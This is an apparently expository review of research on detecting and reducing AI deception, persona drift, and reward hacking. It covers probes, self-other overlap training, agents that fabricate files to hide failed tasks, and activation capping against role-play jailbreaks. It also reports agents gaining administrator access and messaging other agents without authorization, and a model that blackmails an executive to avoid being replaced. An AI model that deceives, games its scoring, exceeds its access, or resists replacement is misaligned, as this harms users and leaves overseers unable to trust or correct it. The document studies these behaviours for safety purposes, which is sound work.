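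They then tested the probe on ten other datasets of honest and deceptive answers. Its average AUC, the probability that it scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one, was 0.689, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best single pair of prompts reached 0.721, and choosing the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797. Probes trained on a dataset's own examples scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, though some of that accuracy may come from incidental features of each dataset. Models seem to represent different kinds of deception differently, so disrupting the activations behind one kind might leave the others intact.

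### Self-other overlap fine-tuning

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) proposes a training method that needs no labelled examples of lies. The idea comes from research on empathy, which has found that unusually altruistic people show more similar brain activity for their own distress and other people's, and that people with psychopathic traits show less. Carauleanu and colleagues argue that a model has no reason to mislead itself, so it should be less inclined to mislead someone else if its activations when dealing with that person resemble those when dealing with itself.

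The training data are pairs of short, unfinished prompts. One prompt tells the model that it has the goal of stealing some item and begins to ask which room it would suggest to itself. The other is the same, except that "Bob" has the goal and would receive the suggestion. The researchers run both prompts through the model and compare the output of the attention mechanism at one layer, such as layer 19 in Mistral-7B. The loss is the mean squared error between the two sets of activations:

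$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SOO}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a^{\text{self}}_i-a^{\text{other}}_i\right)^2$$

If the activations are (1, 4) for the model and (3, 4) for Bob, the loss is ((1 − 3)² + (4 − 4)²)/2 = 2. It falls to zero whenever the two become equal, whether both move to (2, 4) or one moves to match the other. The loss therefore does not determine whether the model comes to treat Bob as it treats itself or to treat itself as it treats Bob.

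Self-other overlap (SOO) differs from rerouting in that it pulls activations on two different texts together and uses no frozen copy of the model. The language-model version has no retain loss to protect other abilities, so the researchers relied on narrow prompts and a single layer to limit damage to them. Training three models five times each took about 65 minutes on one GPU.

### The burglar test

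The main test puts the model in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room holds a cheap object and another an expensive one, and only the model knows which is which. The prompt gives the model the goal of stealing the expensive object and keeping others from stealing it. Bob wants it too, and asks where it is. If the model recommends the room with the cheap object, the answer counts as deceptive.

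Carauleanu and colleagues trained each model with five random seeds and tested each version on 250 examples whose items and rooms had not appeared in training. They measured general ability with MT-Bench, as Zou and colleagues did.

| | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-27B | CalmeRys-78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers, original model | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Deceptive answers, original model told to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
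| Deceptive answers after SOO | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| MT-Bench, before → after | 7.26 → 7.30 | 8.81 → 8.40 | 8.96 → 8.50 |
| "Perspectives" accuracy, before → after | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 95.2% |
| Deceptive answers in "Treasure Hunt", before → after | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |
| Deceptive answers in "Escape Room", before → after | 98.8% → 59.2% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0.5% |

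These are large reductions, and an instruction to be honest had almost no effect. The two larger models became slightly less capable, losing 0.4 to 0.5 points on MT-Bench, whereas circuit breakers lowered the scores of smaller models by less than 0.1.

The "Perspectives" scenario tests whether the model can still distinguish itself from Bob. The model and Bob see the same kind of object in different rooms, and a game-show host asks the model where Bob thinks it is. High scores show that the training did not simply erase the distinction between them. The test is easy, though, because the prompt says which room Bob explored and that he mentioned seeing the object there.

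"Treasure Hunt" and "Escape Room" test whether the effect carries over to other stories. It did on the larger models, but on Mistral it failed in "Treasure Hunt" and was only partial in "Escape Room". Mistral did better across seven rewordings of the burglar story, where its average rate of deception fell from 56.7% to 12.4%. That result deserves some caution, because a model guessing between the two rooms would give the deceptive answer half the time. The two new stories were where the original Mistral deceived almost every time and where the most deception remained after training. An earlier abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% on Mistral, so the starting rate seems to depend heavily on the details of the test.

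The researchers also tried the method on very small networks trained by reinforcement learning. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and a red agent followed it. The blue agent earned reward when the red agent approached the fake landmark, so it learned to lead the red agent there. SOO training brought its behaviour close to that of an agent with no incentive to deceive, even though deception was still rewarded. This is encouraging because training pressure brought misalignment back under BLOCK-EM. But the training pulled together "self" activations, from moments when the red agent was out of sight, and "other" activations, from the same moments with the red agent placed nearby. This trains the blue agent to act as if nobody were following it, which happens to be honest in this game.

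### Is the model being honest, or treating Bob as itself?

A similar doubt applies to the burglar test. Steve Byrnes, a critic of the method, argued in an online discussion that the result is unsurprising. A model asked which room it would suggest to itself names the room with the valuable object, so a model trained to treat this question and the question about Bob alike will give Bob the same answer.

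Vaiana, one of the method's developers, replied that the training prompts mention no rooms and have no obvious completion. He had expected the two answers to become equally likely because the loss is symmetric, but the models consistently moved towards the honest one. His reply makes the result more interesting than Byrnes allows, but it doesn't settle whether the models became honest. After training, one model wrote that it would point Bob to the dining room and that the plastic fork in the bedroom was a decoy to mislead others. This sounds more like a model working out where the valuable object is than one deciding to tell Bob the truth.

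A test in which Bob looks for the fork could distinguish the two explanations. An honest model would send him to the bedroom, while a model that had confused Bob's aims with its own might send him to the espresso machine in the dining room.

Byrnes also objected that the researchers had not compared SOO with ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers. Vaiana agreed that they probably should, but said the paper only set out to show whether the method works at all. He also accepted that they had not shown robust generalisation to other behaviour. Byrnes thinks realistic deception looks more like sycophancy, and it is not clear what pair of prompts would address that. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) makes a related objection, that the method relies mainly on intuition and depends on correctly identifying the model's representations of itself and of others. The words "you" and "Bob" stand in for self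 and other, but a model may represent a real user quite differently from a burglar in a story.

Almost all the evidence for SOO still appears to come from the group that proposed it, so an independent replication with ordinary fine-tuning as a control would be valuable.

### The motive comes from the prompt

The burglar prompt contains no instruction to lie, so the choice to mislead Bob is the model's own. But the motive comes from the prompt, which gives the model the goal of stealing. The prompt then offers two answers, and the lie is the obvious way to reach that goal. In some rewordings the model only "wants" the object, but the prompt still supplies the goal. The test therefore falls between input-triggered harm and self-originated misalignment.

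The model may also treat the prompt as fiction. Smith and colleagues compare such tests to acting, where a performer says false things to an audience that knows the play is invented. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a benchmark scenario in which a secret service agent conceals a security breach from the President, it wrote the lie like a short story, describing the agent's posture and gaze. A scenario about a house containing a burglar, a plastic fork and an espresso machine is about as unrealistic. Training that changes how a model plays such a role may not change what it tells its users.

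Smith and colleagues are mainly concerned with strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play misleads its owner, but this may not be strategic, since the dog may simply have learned that whining opens the door. Researchers can test whether a behaviour is strategic by changing what the target believes and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. In the burglar test, they could tell the model that Bob expects a lie and will search whichever room the model doesn't name. A model that reasoned about Bob's beliefs would then name the room with the expensive object, whereas a model with a learned reflex would still name the room with the cheap one.

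Removing the motive from the prompt makes it less clear that the model is deceiving anyone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who asked a model whether one entity could contact another under explicit rules. They took a lopsided pattern of errors as a sign of a hidden intention to deceive, but the errors could also come from limited ability. According to the paper, researchers who claim that deception is self-initiated must show both that misleading the recipient is part of why the model prefers its answer and that this objective is the model's own. Neither the burglar test nor Wu and colleagues' experiment meets that standard.

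### Agents that conceal a failed task

Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, using tasks that give the agent no motive to deceive. Each task contains an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file, and the agent must either report or conceal it. Some agents guess at the missing information, or fabricate the file and present the task as complete.

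This setting is much closer to self-originated misalignment. The obstacle is a kind of cue, but not a trigger, because it appears in both honest and deceptive runs. Researchers can also get around the lack of fixed content by comparing the agent's report with what happened during the run and labelling the run afterwards.

Li and colleagues used Qwen3-14B and collected 1,500 runs for training and 500 for testing, half of them honest and half deceptive. In each run they found the *decisive step*, the first one at which the agent's behaviour reveals the outcome, and used only activations from earlier steps. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the agent's tokens within a step and then over the steps. A separately trained network measures how far this summary $g$ is from the honest and deceptive training runs, which gives a score:

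$$s=\text{distance}(g,\ \text{honest runs})-\text{distance}(g,\ \text{deceptive runs})$$

A high score means that the run resembles the deceptive ones more closely, and the detector flags any run whose score reaches a threshold.

The detector's AUC was 0.894 when it used every step before the decisive one, and 0.904 when the researchers trained and tested it without the last seven of those steps. Deception therefore seems predictable well before the decisive step, though the two figures probably cover different runs, because the second requires runs with more than seven earlier steps. The signal was much weaker early in a run. Detectors given only the first step averaged 0.512, barely better than guessing, while those given ten steps averaged 0.800. This suggests that most of the signal develops as the agent works, rather than being present in its response to the task description.

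The researchers then steered the flagged runs and left the others alone. They computed an honesty direction by subtracting the average activations of deceptive runs from those of honest ones, and added it at every layer while the agent continued. The share of honest outcomes rose from 50.0% to 71.6%. Their figures imply the following breakdown:

| Outcome without steering | Flagged? | Runs | Ended honest | Ended deceptive | Ended invalid |
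|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Yes | 216 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Deceptive | No | 34 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| Honest | Yes | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| Honest | No | 202 | 202 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 500 | 358 | 135 | 7 |

Most of the remaining deception came from runs that the detector caught but the steering failed to change. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that success at detecting deception can differ from success at controlling it, so a direction that predicts a lie well may not be the best one for preventing it.

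The 13 honest runs that became deceptive would matter more in ordinary use. Li and colleagues made half of the test runs deceptive, but a deployed agent would presumably deceive less often. If 50 out of 1,000 runs would otherwise be deceptive and the same rates applied, steering would make about 24 of those 50 honest but turn about 49 of the 950 honest runs deceptive. At these rates, steering reduces the number of deceptive runs only if more than about a tenth would otherwise be deceptive. A developer could raise the detector's threshold to spare honest runs, but the detector would then miss more deceptive ones.

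Several other features of the experiment make the gain uncertain. The researchers report results for the steering strength that gave the most honest outcomes on those same test runs, which favours the method. They don't report a comparison with a random direction of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from the honesty direction and how much from disturbing runs that could have ended honestly or deceptively. The experiment also covers only one model.

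Li and colleagues acknowledge that their labels describe behaviour, not intent. An agent that invents a file might be trying to mislead its user, or it might have learned in training to always produce a result that looks finished. The difference matters little to a user who relies on the file, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether the same detector would catch a model with a plan to deceive.

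A deception detector that works while the agent runs may be unreliable as a training signal. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training against a detector produced honest models in some settings and undetected deception in others.

### When a model commits to deceiving

Knowing when a model decides to lie helps in using steering to prevent the lie. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) studied this in four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They built five situations that, like the burglar test, give the model a motive to deceive without instructing it to. One is a card game in which players can bluff, and others involve a car seller who knows about hidden defects and an investment adviser who earns more by recommending the worst product.

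The researchers kept the model's reasoning up to a given sentence $k$ and let the model finish it 50 times. The share of these continuations that end in deception is $\hat p(k)$, and the effect of the sentence is

$$\Delta_k=\hat p(k)-\hat p(k-1)$$

If 10 of the 50 continuations are deceptive before a sentence and 35 after it, the share rises from 0.2 to 0.7, so $\Delta_k$ is 0.5. Merrill and Srivastava call any rise above 0.3 a deceptive *commitment juncture*.

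Where these junctures occurred, the first came on average between 57% and 67% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model, so much of the reasoning happened before the model leaned clearly towards deception. This fits the weak early signal in Li and colleagues' agents. But junctures appeared in 58.2% of deceptive traces from one model and in only 16.0% from another, so in many cases the shift must have been more gradual.

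People who read the reasoning mostly recognised the point where the model committed to deception. A majority of readers predicted deception in 26.1% of cases when the excerpt stopped just before the commitment sentence, and in 78.7% when it included that sentence. Word-based classifiers did much worse in a new situation. When they were trained on four of the five situations and tested on the remaining one, the best average AUC was 0.544, as the vocabulary of bluffing at cards is little help in recognising a dishonest car sale.

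Classifiers that used the model's activations did better, with AUCs between 0.645 and 0.714. Adding measures of which earlier text the model attended to raised the best result to 0.755. This is well below the 0.89 to 0.90 that Li and colleagues report, but Merrill and Srivastava's test is harder because it uses a situation absent from the classifiers' training data. Li and colleagues' test runs came from the same five kinds of task as their training runs.

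Merrill and Srivastava also looked for the parts of each model that support the commitment. Attention heads are small units within a layer that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Using only the card game, they selected between 0.8% and 8.3% of each model's heads, then replaced those heads' activations with ones from honest continuations. This made the deceptive commitment sentence between 30.7% and 77.3% less probable in the other four situations. Replacing random heads usually had a much smaller effect. Some of the mechanism behind deception therefore seems to carry over between situations, even if the wording does not.

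The effect on behaviour was more modest. In one model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers picked points in the reasoning just before the model was likely to commit to deception, and steered the selected heads towards honesty for the next 50 tokens. Deceptive outcomes fell from 63.0% to 51.9% on average, with a drop in every situation. The researchers deliberately kept the intervention short, and note that the model can still commit to deception later in its reasoning. They expect stronger steering to achieve more. That is plausible, but stronger steering would also change more of the reasoning that would have stayed honest.

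Their labels also have a weakness. In one situation, a guide who is paid per instruction directs someone through a maze, and any move off the shortest route counts as deceptive. A guide who is bad at mazes would get the same label as one who lengthens the route to earn more, so a method that reduced this kind of "deception" might only have made the model better at finding the shortest route.

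## Persona drift in long conversations

A conversation can go wrong gradually over many exchanges, while deception can arise within a single chain of reasoning. For example, a lonely user might confide in a chatbot that answers sensibly at first but later promises to be the only companion the user will ever need. The user never asks for harmful content, and no single message looks like an attack. Circuit breakers have trouble stopping even deliberate multi-turn attacks.

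*Persona drift* occurs when a model's activations and behaviour move away from its trained assistant character during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured it in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and proposed a way to limit it while the model runs.

### From 275 characters to one direction

A persona vector starts from a single named trait. Lu and colleagues instead collected many characters and looked for what separates them from the model's default. They used a language model to help write 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and five system prompts for each role. They combined every prompt with the same 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role.

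A second language model classified each answer as fully playing the role, partly playing it while still identifying as an AI, or not playing it. The researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of the fully role-playing answers to get a *role vector*. They made separate vectors from the partly role-playing answers, and required at least ten answers for each vector.

The models also answered the questions as themselves, with a neutral system prompt or none. At each layer, the Assistant Axis is the average default activation minus the average of the role vectors:

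$$v=\bar h_{\text{default}}-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\bar h_r$$

Here $R$ is the set of roles that the model fully played and $\bar h_r$ is the vector for role $r$. Suppose the default activation is (6, 2) and there are two role vectors, (1, 0) and (3, 4). The role vectors average to (2, 2), and subtracting this from the default gives an axis of (4, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length 1. The projection along the axis is 6 for the default and 1 and 3 for the roles. A higher projection means the model is closer to its usual assistant character.

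Two results suggest that an average over characters as varied as ghosts, jesters and editors is meaningful. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the leading direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant, with the default assistant close to one extreme. The Assistant Axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with this direction at each model's middle layer.

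Steering also changed behaviour as expected. When the researchers told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. After they steered it away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

The axis is only one way to summarise a character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction but uses it only as a measuring scale and does not claim it is the unique direction for the assistant. This reading seems safer because a different list of roles would give a somewhat different average.

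### Conversations that moved the models

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. They wrote five user profiles for each domain and generated 20 topics for each profile, which gave 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took turns playing the user, so that the results would not depend on one simulated user's habits. The target models had no system prompt.

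The models mostly stayed near the assistant end in coding and writing conversations. They moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user. Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices, and Llama drifted most when users pressed it about AI subjectivity.

Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the projection high. It fell when users disclosed distress, demanded that the model describe its inner experience or accused it of performing a routine.

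A model's projection on the axis measures its departure from the default assistant better than it measures the risk of harmful answers. A separate experiment used role prompts to place the models at 2,750 different starting points, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. Lower projections correlated moderately with higher rates of harmful answers ($|r|$ between 0.39 and 0.52). Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful answers, but further away the rate depended on the character. A demon gave more harmful answers than an angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant.

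### Whether drift accumulates

Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, describes the models as drifting away "steadily" in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. Each message may push the model a little further from its previous position. Or the model's position may depend mostly on the latest message, with messages becoming more extreme as the conversation goes on.

The two accounts make different predictions. Suppose a model starts at position 10 and the user sends three equally unsettling messages. If their effects build up, the model might move to 9, 8 and then 7, changing by the same amount each time. If the model responds mainly to the latest message, it might move straight to 7 and stay there. Each message then leads to the same position, but the changes are −3, 0 and 0.

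Lu and colleagues tested how well a user's message predicts the position of the model's next reply along the axis, and how well it predicts the change from the previous reply. They converted about 15,000 user messages into embeddings (vectors that summarise meaning) and used regression to predict both. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in the change. This counts against drift simply building up inside the model.

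Drift is also reversible. In one conversation, a jailbreak that told Qwen to play a broker of insider information moved it far from the assistant end, and ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought it back. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

The case studies nevertheless show conversations getting worse over time. In one, a simulated user suggested that Qwen was conscious. Qwen hedged at first but became more agreeable as the user kept pushing. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality," then praised the user as a pioneer.

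Each reply could depend mainly on the user's latest message and the conversation could still escalate, because the user's next message depends on what the model has just written. If the model agrees with a strange belief, the user may express a stranger one, which moves the model further. The build-up would then be in the text of the conversation.

This feedback also makes the regression harder to interpret. A message late in a conversation reflects what came before it, so some of its predictive power may come from that history. Including both the message and the model's previous position in the regression would better separate the message's effect from that of the history.

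Another approach is to keep the question the same and vary the history. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, used 57 real agent sessions, 48 of them in software engineering, that ran for up to 2,484 user turns. At several points they copied the session, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was, and discarded the copy. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how well they kept to the usual assistant manner, which includes disclaiming personal preferences.

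In one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real history than after filler. Across all 57 sessions, the shift was present at the first of ten checkpoints and declined slightly afterwards. Condensing earlier parts of the session to save space (compaction) changed the gap by only 0.03 points on average. Shuffled histories and histories from unrelated sessions had similar effects.

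*ContextEcho* measured something different from Lu and colleagues' study, so it does not necessarily contradict their finding that coding keeps models stable. A model that names Python as its favourite language departs harmlessly from its usual manner and may not move far along the Assistant Axis. The size of the effect in *ContextEcho* is uncertain. The main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points across the sessions, but five judges disagreed even about its direction. The ranking of models was more consistent. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points while GPT-6 barely changed, so the effect persists in at least one newer model.

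Conversation length matters when a model has to keep to an assigned role. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes several studies in which models followed role instructions less closely as conversations grew, in one case within eight rounds. One proposed cause is that the model attends less to the system prompt as more text accumulates. In one of those studies, the models eventually returned to their default behaviour. Lu and colleagues instead studied movement away from the default, without a system prompt. In that setting, the content of recent messages seems to matter more than the number of turns.

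### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues' remedy, *activation capping*, leaves an activation alone unless its projection on the Assistant Axis falls too low. At each chosen layer, and for every token, it applies

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\,0)$$

where $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ is the minimum projection. If the projection is 2 and the minimum is 5, then min(2 − 5, 0) = −3, so the rule adds $3v$ and the projection becomes 5. If the projection is 7, then min(7 − 5, 0) = 0 and nothing changes. Ordinary steering would add $3v$ in both cases, raising 7 to 10 even though the model had not drifted.

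The name is slightly confusing, because this "cap" is a lower limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls the same operation a floor and uses "cap" for an upper limit.

To choose the floor, the researchers measured the projections of 912,000 answers in which the models behaved normally or took on other characters and traits. They tested the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections as the floor. The 25th best balanced reducing harmful answers with preserving the models' abilities. It was also close to the average projection of ordinary assistant replies.

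Capping is less selective than Anthropic implies when it calls the method a "light-touch" intervention that acts only when activations leave the normal range. A floor near the average would also alter many ordinary replies, perhaps half of them if their projections spread evenly around it. The changes may be small, and the ability tests suggest that they do little damage.

Capping one layer was not enough to produce useful effects. The researchers tried ranges of layers with different widths and depths, and settled on layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They did not test capping on Gemma.

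### The evidence that capping works

The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play someone likely to comply with a harmful request, such as a hacker or an extremist. Without a defence, these succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

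Even after a 60% reduction from those starting rates, between 26% and 35% of the jailbreaks would still succeed. The researchers also chose the layers and the floor based on results from these tests, so the method could perform somewhat worse on new jailbreaks.

More importantly, this tests input-triggered harm, because the user assigns the model a villainous role and asks for something harmful. The evidence on drift that nobody intends comes from a few case studies, in which the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping on. With capping, Qwen questioned the user's theory about AI consciousness instead of endorsing it. Both models encouraged isolated users to seek contact with other people, and Llama recognised signs of a mental health emergency that it had missed without capping.

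These are the right kinds of improvement, but the researchers used only a few transcripts, which they selected because the original conversations had gone badly. In a replayed script, the user's messages also stay the same however the model replies. A more careful early reply might calm a real user and prevent the escalation, or the user might push harder. A convincing test would run many new conversations with and without capping and compare how often they ended in harm.

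The benchmarks also leave out fiction and role-play, where users may want the model to move away from its usual character. Requests for a distinctive voice were among the messages that lowered the projection, so capping might make a model's writing duller without affecting its math score.

Capping also cannot correct faults in the assistant character itself. If training has made the default assistant inclined to flatter people, it can keep flattering them without its projection falling below the floor.

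### The same axis in other languages

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the extraction in Qwen with 30 roles and 50 questions. The resulting English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, so the direction does not depend much on using the full list of roles. This result does not replicate the drift experiment.

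Yoo and colleagues then extracted an axis in each of 30 other languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate Swahili extractions had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so noise alone probably does not explain the difference between the Swahili and English axes. Languages with less text on the web generally had axes less like the English one, though Chinese was a clear exception.

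The English floor transferred badly because the model's average *default* activation was already below it in all 30 languages. Capping would therefore alter ordinary replies in all of them, and would change replies most in languages with little training text. A developer would need to set the floor separately for each language, or at least check how it affects normal conversations.

The direction itself transferred better across languages. Yoo and colleagues tested steering on a translated role-play jailbreak in nine languages, and harmful assistance fell from 51.1% to 22.9% at the strongest setting. When they steered away from the assistant, harmful assistance was only 2.1 percentage points higher with a language's own axis than with the English one.

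### Training stability into the weights

Capping doesn't change the weights, so it has to run whenever the model does, and anyone running an open model can leave it out. Lu and colleagues suggest preventative steering as an alternative, which here would mean pushing the model *away* from the assistant during training.

Another option would be to penalise the model during training for falling below the floor. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a comparable floor both as a training loss and while the model runs, though its purpose is to keep a model's descriptions of its own behaviour in coherent English. Nobody seems to have published a version for the Assistant Axis. As with BLOCK-EM, a model might stay within the limit and still learn the unwanted behaviour another way.

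The closest training methods target the behaviour instead of the axis. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) starts from the finding that a list of biographical facts in the prompt can make a model adopt that person's identity. The researchers built 200 training pairs from facts about Hitler. Each input contained 4 to 32 facts followed by a question, and the target was the original model's answer to the question alone. They mixed in 200 ordinary examples to preserve the model's abilities.

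With one variant of this training, Gemma 2 27B adopted none of the 44 identities in the test, 43 of which were new to it. Training took about 12 minutes on one GPU. The model learned not to adopt any identity from such facts, even a harmless one, which could be a drawback for users who want historical role-play. The facts also appear all at once, whereas the conversations in the case studies escalate gradually.

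*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) trains Llama-3.1-8B to suppress traits such as sycophancy, then continues each test conversation with four scripted follow-up questions. Suppression of sycophancy stayed between 94.5 and 99.5 out of 100 over the five turns, but fell to 75.5 when another model made five attempts to reword the prompt. Throughout the multi-turn test, a system instruction told the model to show the trait. The test therefore measures whether the model can keep resisting an explicit request, whereas the users in Lu and colleagues' case studies drew the models out of character without being told to elicit any named trait.

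## Reward hacking and harm spread over long agent runs

When models drifted from their assistant character in conversation, much of the pressure came from the user. An agent working alone on a programming task has a goal, some tools and a way of being scored, and may take thousands of steps before anyone looks at the result. If it can't reach the goal honestly, the pressure to misbehave comes from the task and from whatever behavior training rewarded on similar tasks.

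*Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task. For example, a model might write a function that passes its tests but fails on other inputs, which is usually more of a nuisance than a danger. The concern is that rewarding such shortcuts in training also teaches the model broader misbehavior.

### How a rewarded shortcut spreads

Models trained to game the scoring of harmless everyday tasks can develop broadly misaligned strategies. Taylor and colleagues found this using School of Reward Hacks, a dataset they created in 2025 that shows an assistant gaming such tasks. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) uses the same dataset and cites their finding. The result resembles the emergent misalignment that follows training on bad advice. In reinforcement learning, nobody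 has to write the bad examples, because training makes any cheat that scores well more likely.

OpenAI gives examples from its training runs in its August 2026 technical report on an attack by its agents. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a test site, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator access to the machine and used it to change the time. The post matched the instructions, so the agent received a reward, which can reinforce similar intrusions elsewhere.

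OpenAI reviewed the models' chain of thought (their written reasoning) from these runs. Cheating had risen over the training runs that contributed to the attack. In one run, agents also probed infrastructure outside their task increasingly often. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the messaging grew out of legitimate training with a collaboration tool, and that some agents carried the behaviour over to tasks where the tool was switched off.

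This evidence comes from a frontier developer's real training, which makes it more relevant than another experiment on a small model. But OpenAI did not train a comparison model without the rewarded cheats, so some of the rise may reflect growing ability, since a more capable agent finds more loopholes. Most of the cheating was fairly mundane, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI points out that developers sometimes want a clever shortcut.

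### What activations show during a hack

Wilhelm and colleagues tested whether a model's activations reveal reward hacking as it writes. They fine-tuned three small open models twice, once on ordinary instructions (the "control" version) and once on School of Reward Hacks. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the last four layers, then trained a classifier for each layer to tell the two versions apart. For token $t$ and layer $\ell$, the classifier gives a probability of hacking $p_{t,\ell}$. The monitor averages these over the set of tokens $T$ and the set of layers $L$:

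$$P(\text{hack})=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}p_{t,\ell}$$

The monitor flags the answer if the result is at least 0.5. The researchers then tried the monitor on model versions whose training data mixed hacks with ordinary instructions, and compared its decisions with GPT-4o's judgement of the answers. The table gives F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks that the monitor catches.

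| Share of hacks in the training data | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor wasn't trained on any of the mixed versions, so the signal carries over to some extent. However, its training labels recorded which version of the model produced an activation, not whether the answer was a hack, so it may partly have learned to detect traces of the fine-tuning data, such as tone. High F1 scores don't rule this out, because a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.947 if 90% of a model's answers were hacks. A harder test would be to separate hacks from honest answers produced by the same version of the model.

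When the models reasoned before answering, the signal was strongest early on in Llama and grew towards the end in Qwen. In Falcon, its timing depended on the training mixture. Compared with answering directly, reasoning strengthened the signal in the Llama and Falcon versions with 5% or 10% hacks, but had a weaker or opposite effect in Qwen. The reasoning was at most about 512 tokens long, so these results provide little evidence about an agent that works for hours.

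Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotion concepts, which are less specific than hacking. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, then averaged its activations on each emotion's stories. They subtracted the average across all the emotions to get a vector for each emotion, and removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text. The researchers stress that these vectors represent *concepts* of emotions and do not imply that the model feels anything.

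The vector for "desperate" was related to cheating. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, describes coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, the model had to add a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Activation along the desperate vector was low during the first attempt and rose after each failure. It spiked when the model considered cheating, then subsided once a shortcut passed the tests.

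Steering showed that the connection was causal. Adding the desperate vector increased reward hacking across a set of such tasks, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. In a blackmail test, the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail 22% of the time without steering. The desperate vector raised that rate and the calm vector lowered it. Anthropic says the released model rarely behaves this way.

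Reading the model's reasoning would not always have revealed the pressure. When the researchers steered the model away from calm, it cheated and wrote outbursts in capital letters. Steering it towards desperation increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning remained composed and methodical. Steering may make the model's text match its activations less closely than in ordinary use, so it is unclear how often composed reasoning would accompany desperation without steering.

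Steering a model toward calm is a promising control because it acts on a pressure that precedes many different hacks, so developers don't have to list the hacks in advance. But repeated failure also precedes a lot of honest hard work, and a calmer model might give up sooner. Suppressing an unpleasant emotion also isn't necessarily safe. Reducing the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common, as did moderate anger, while strong anger led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company.

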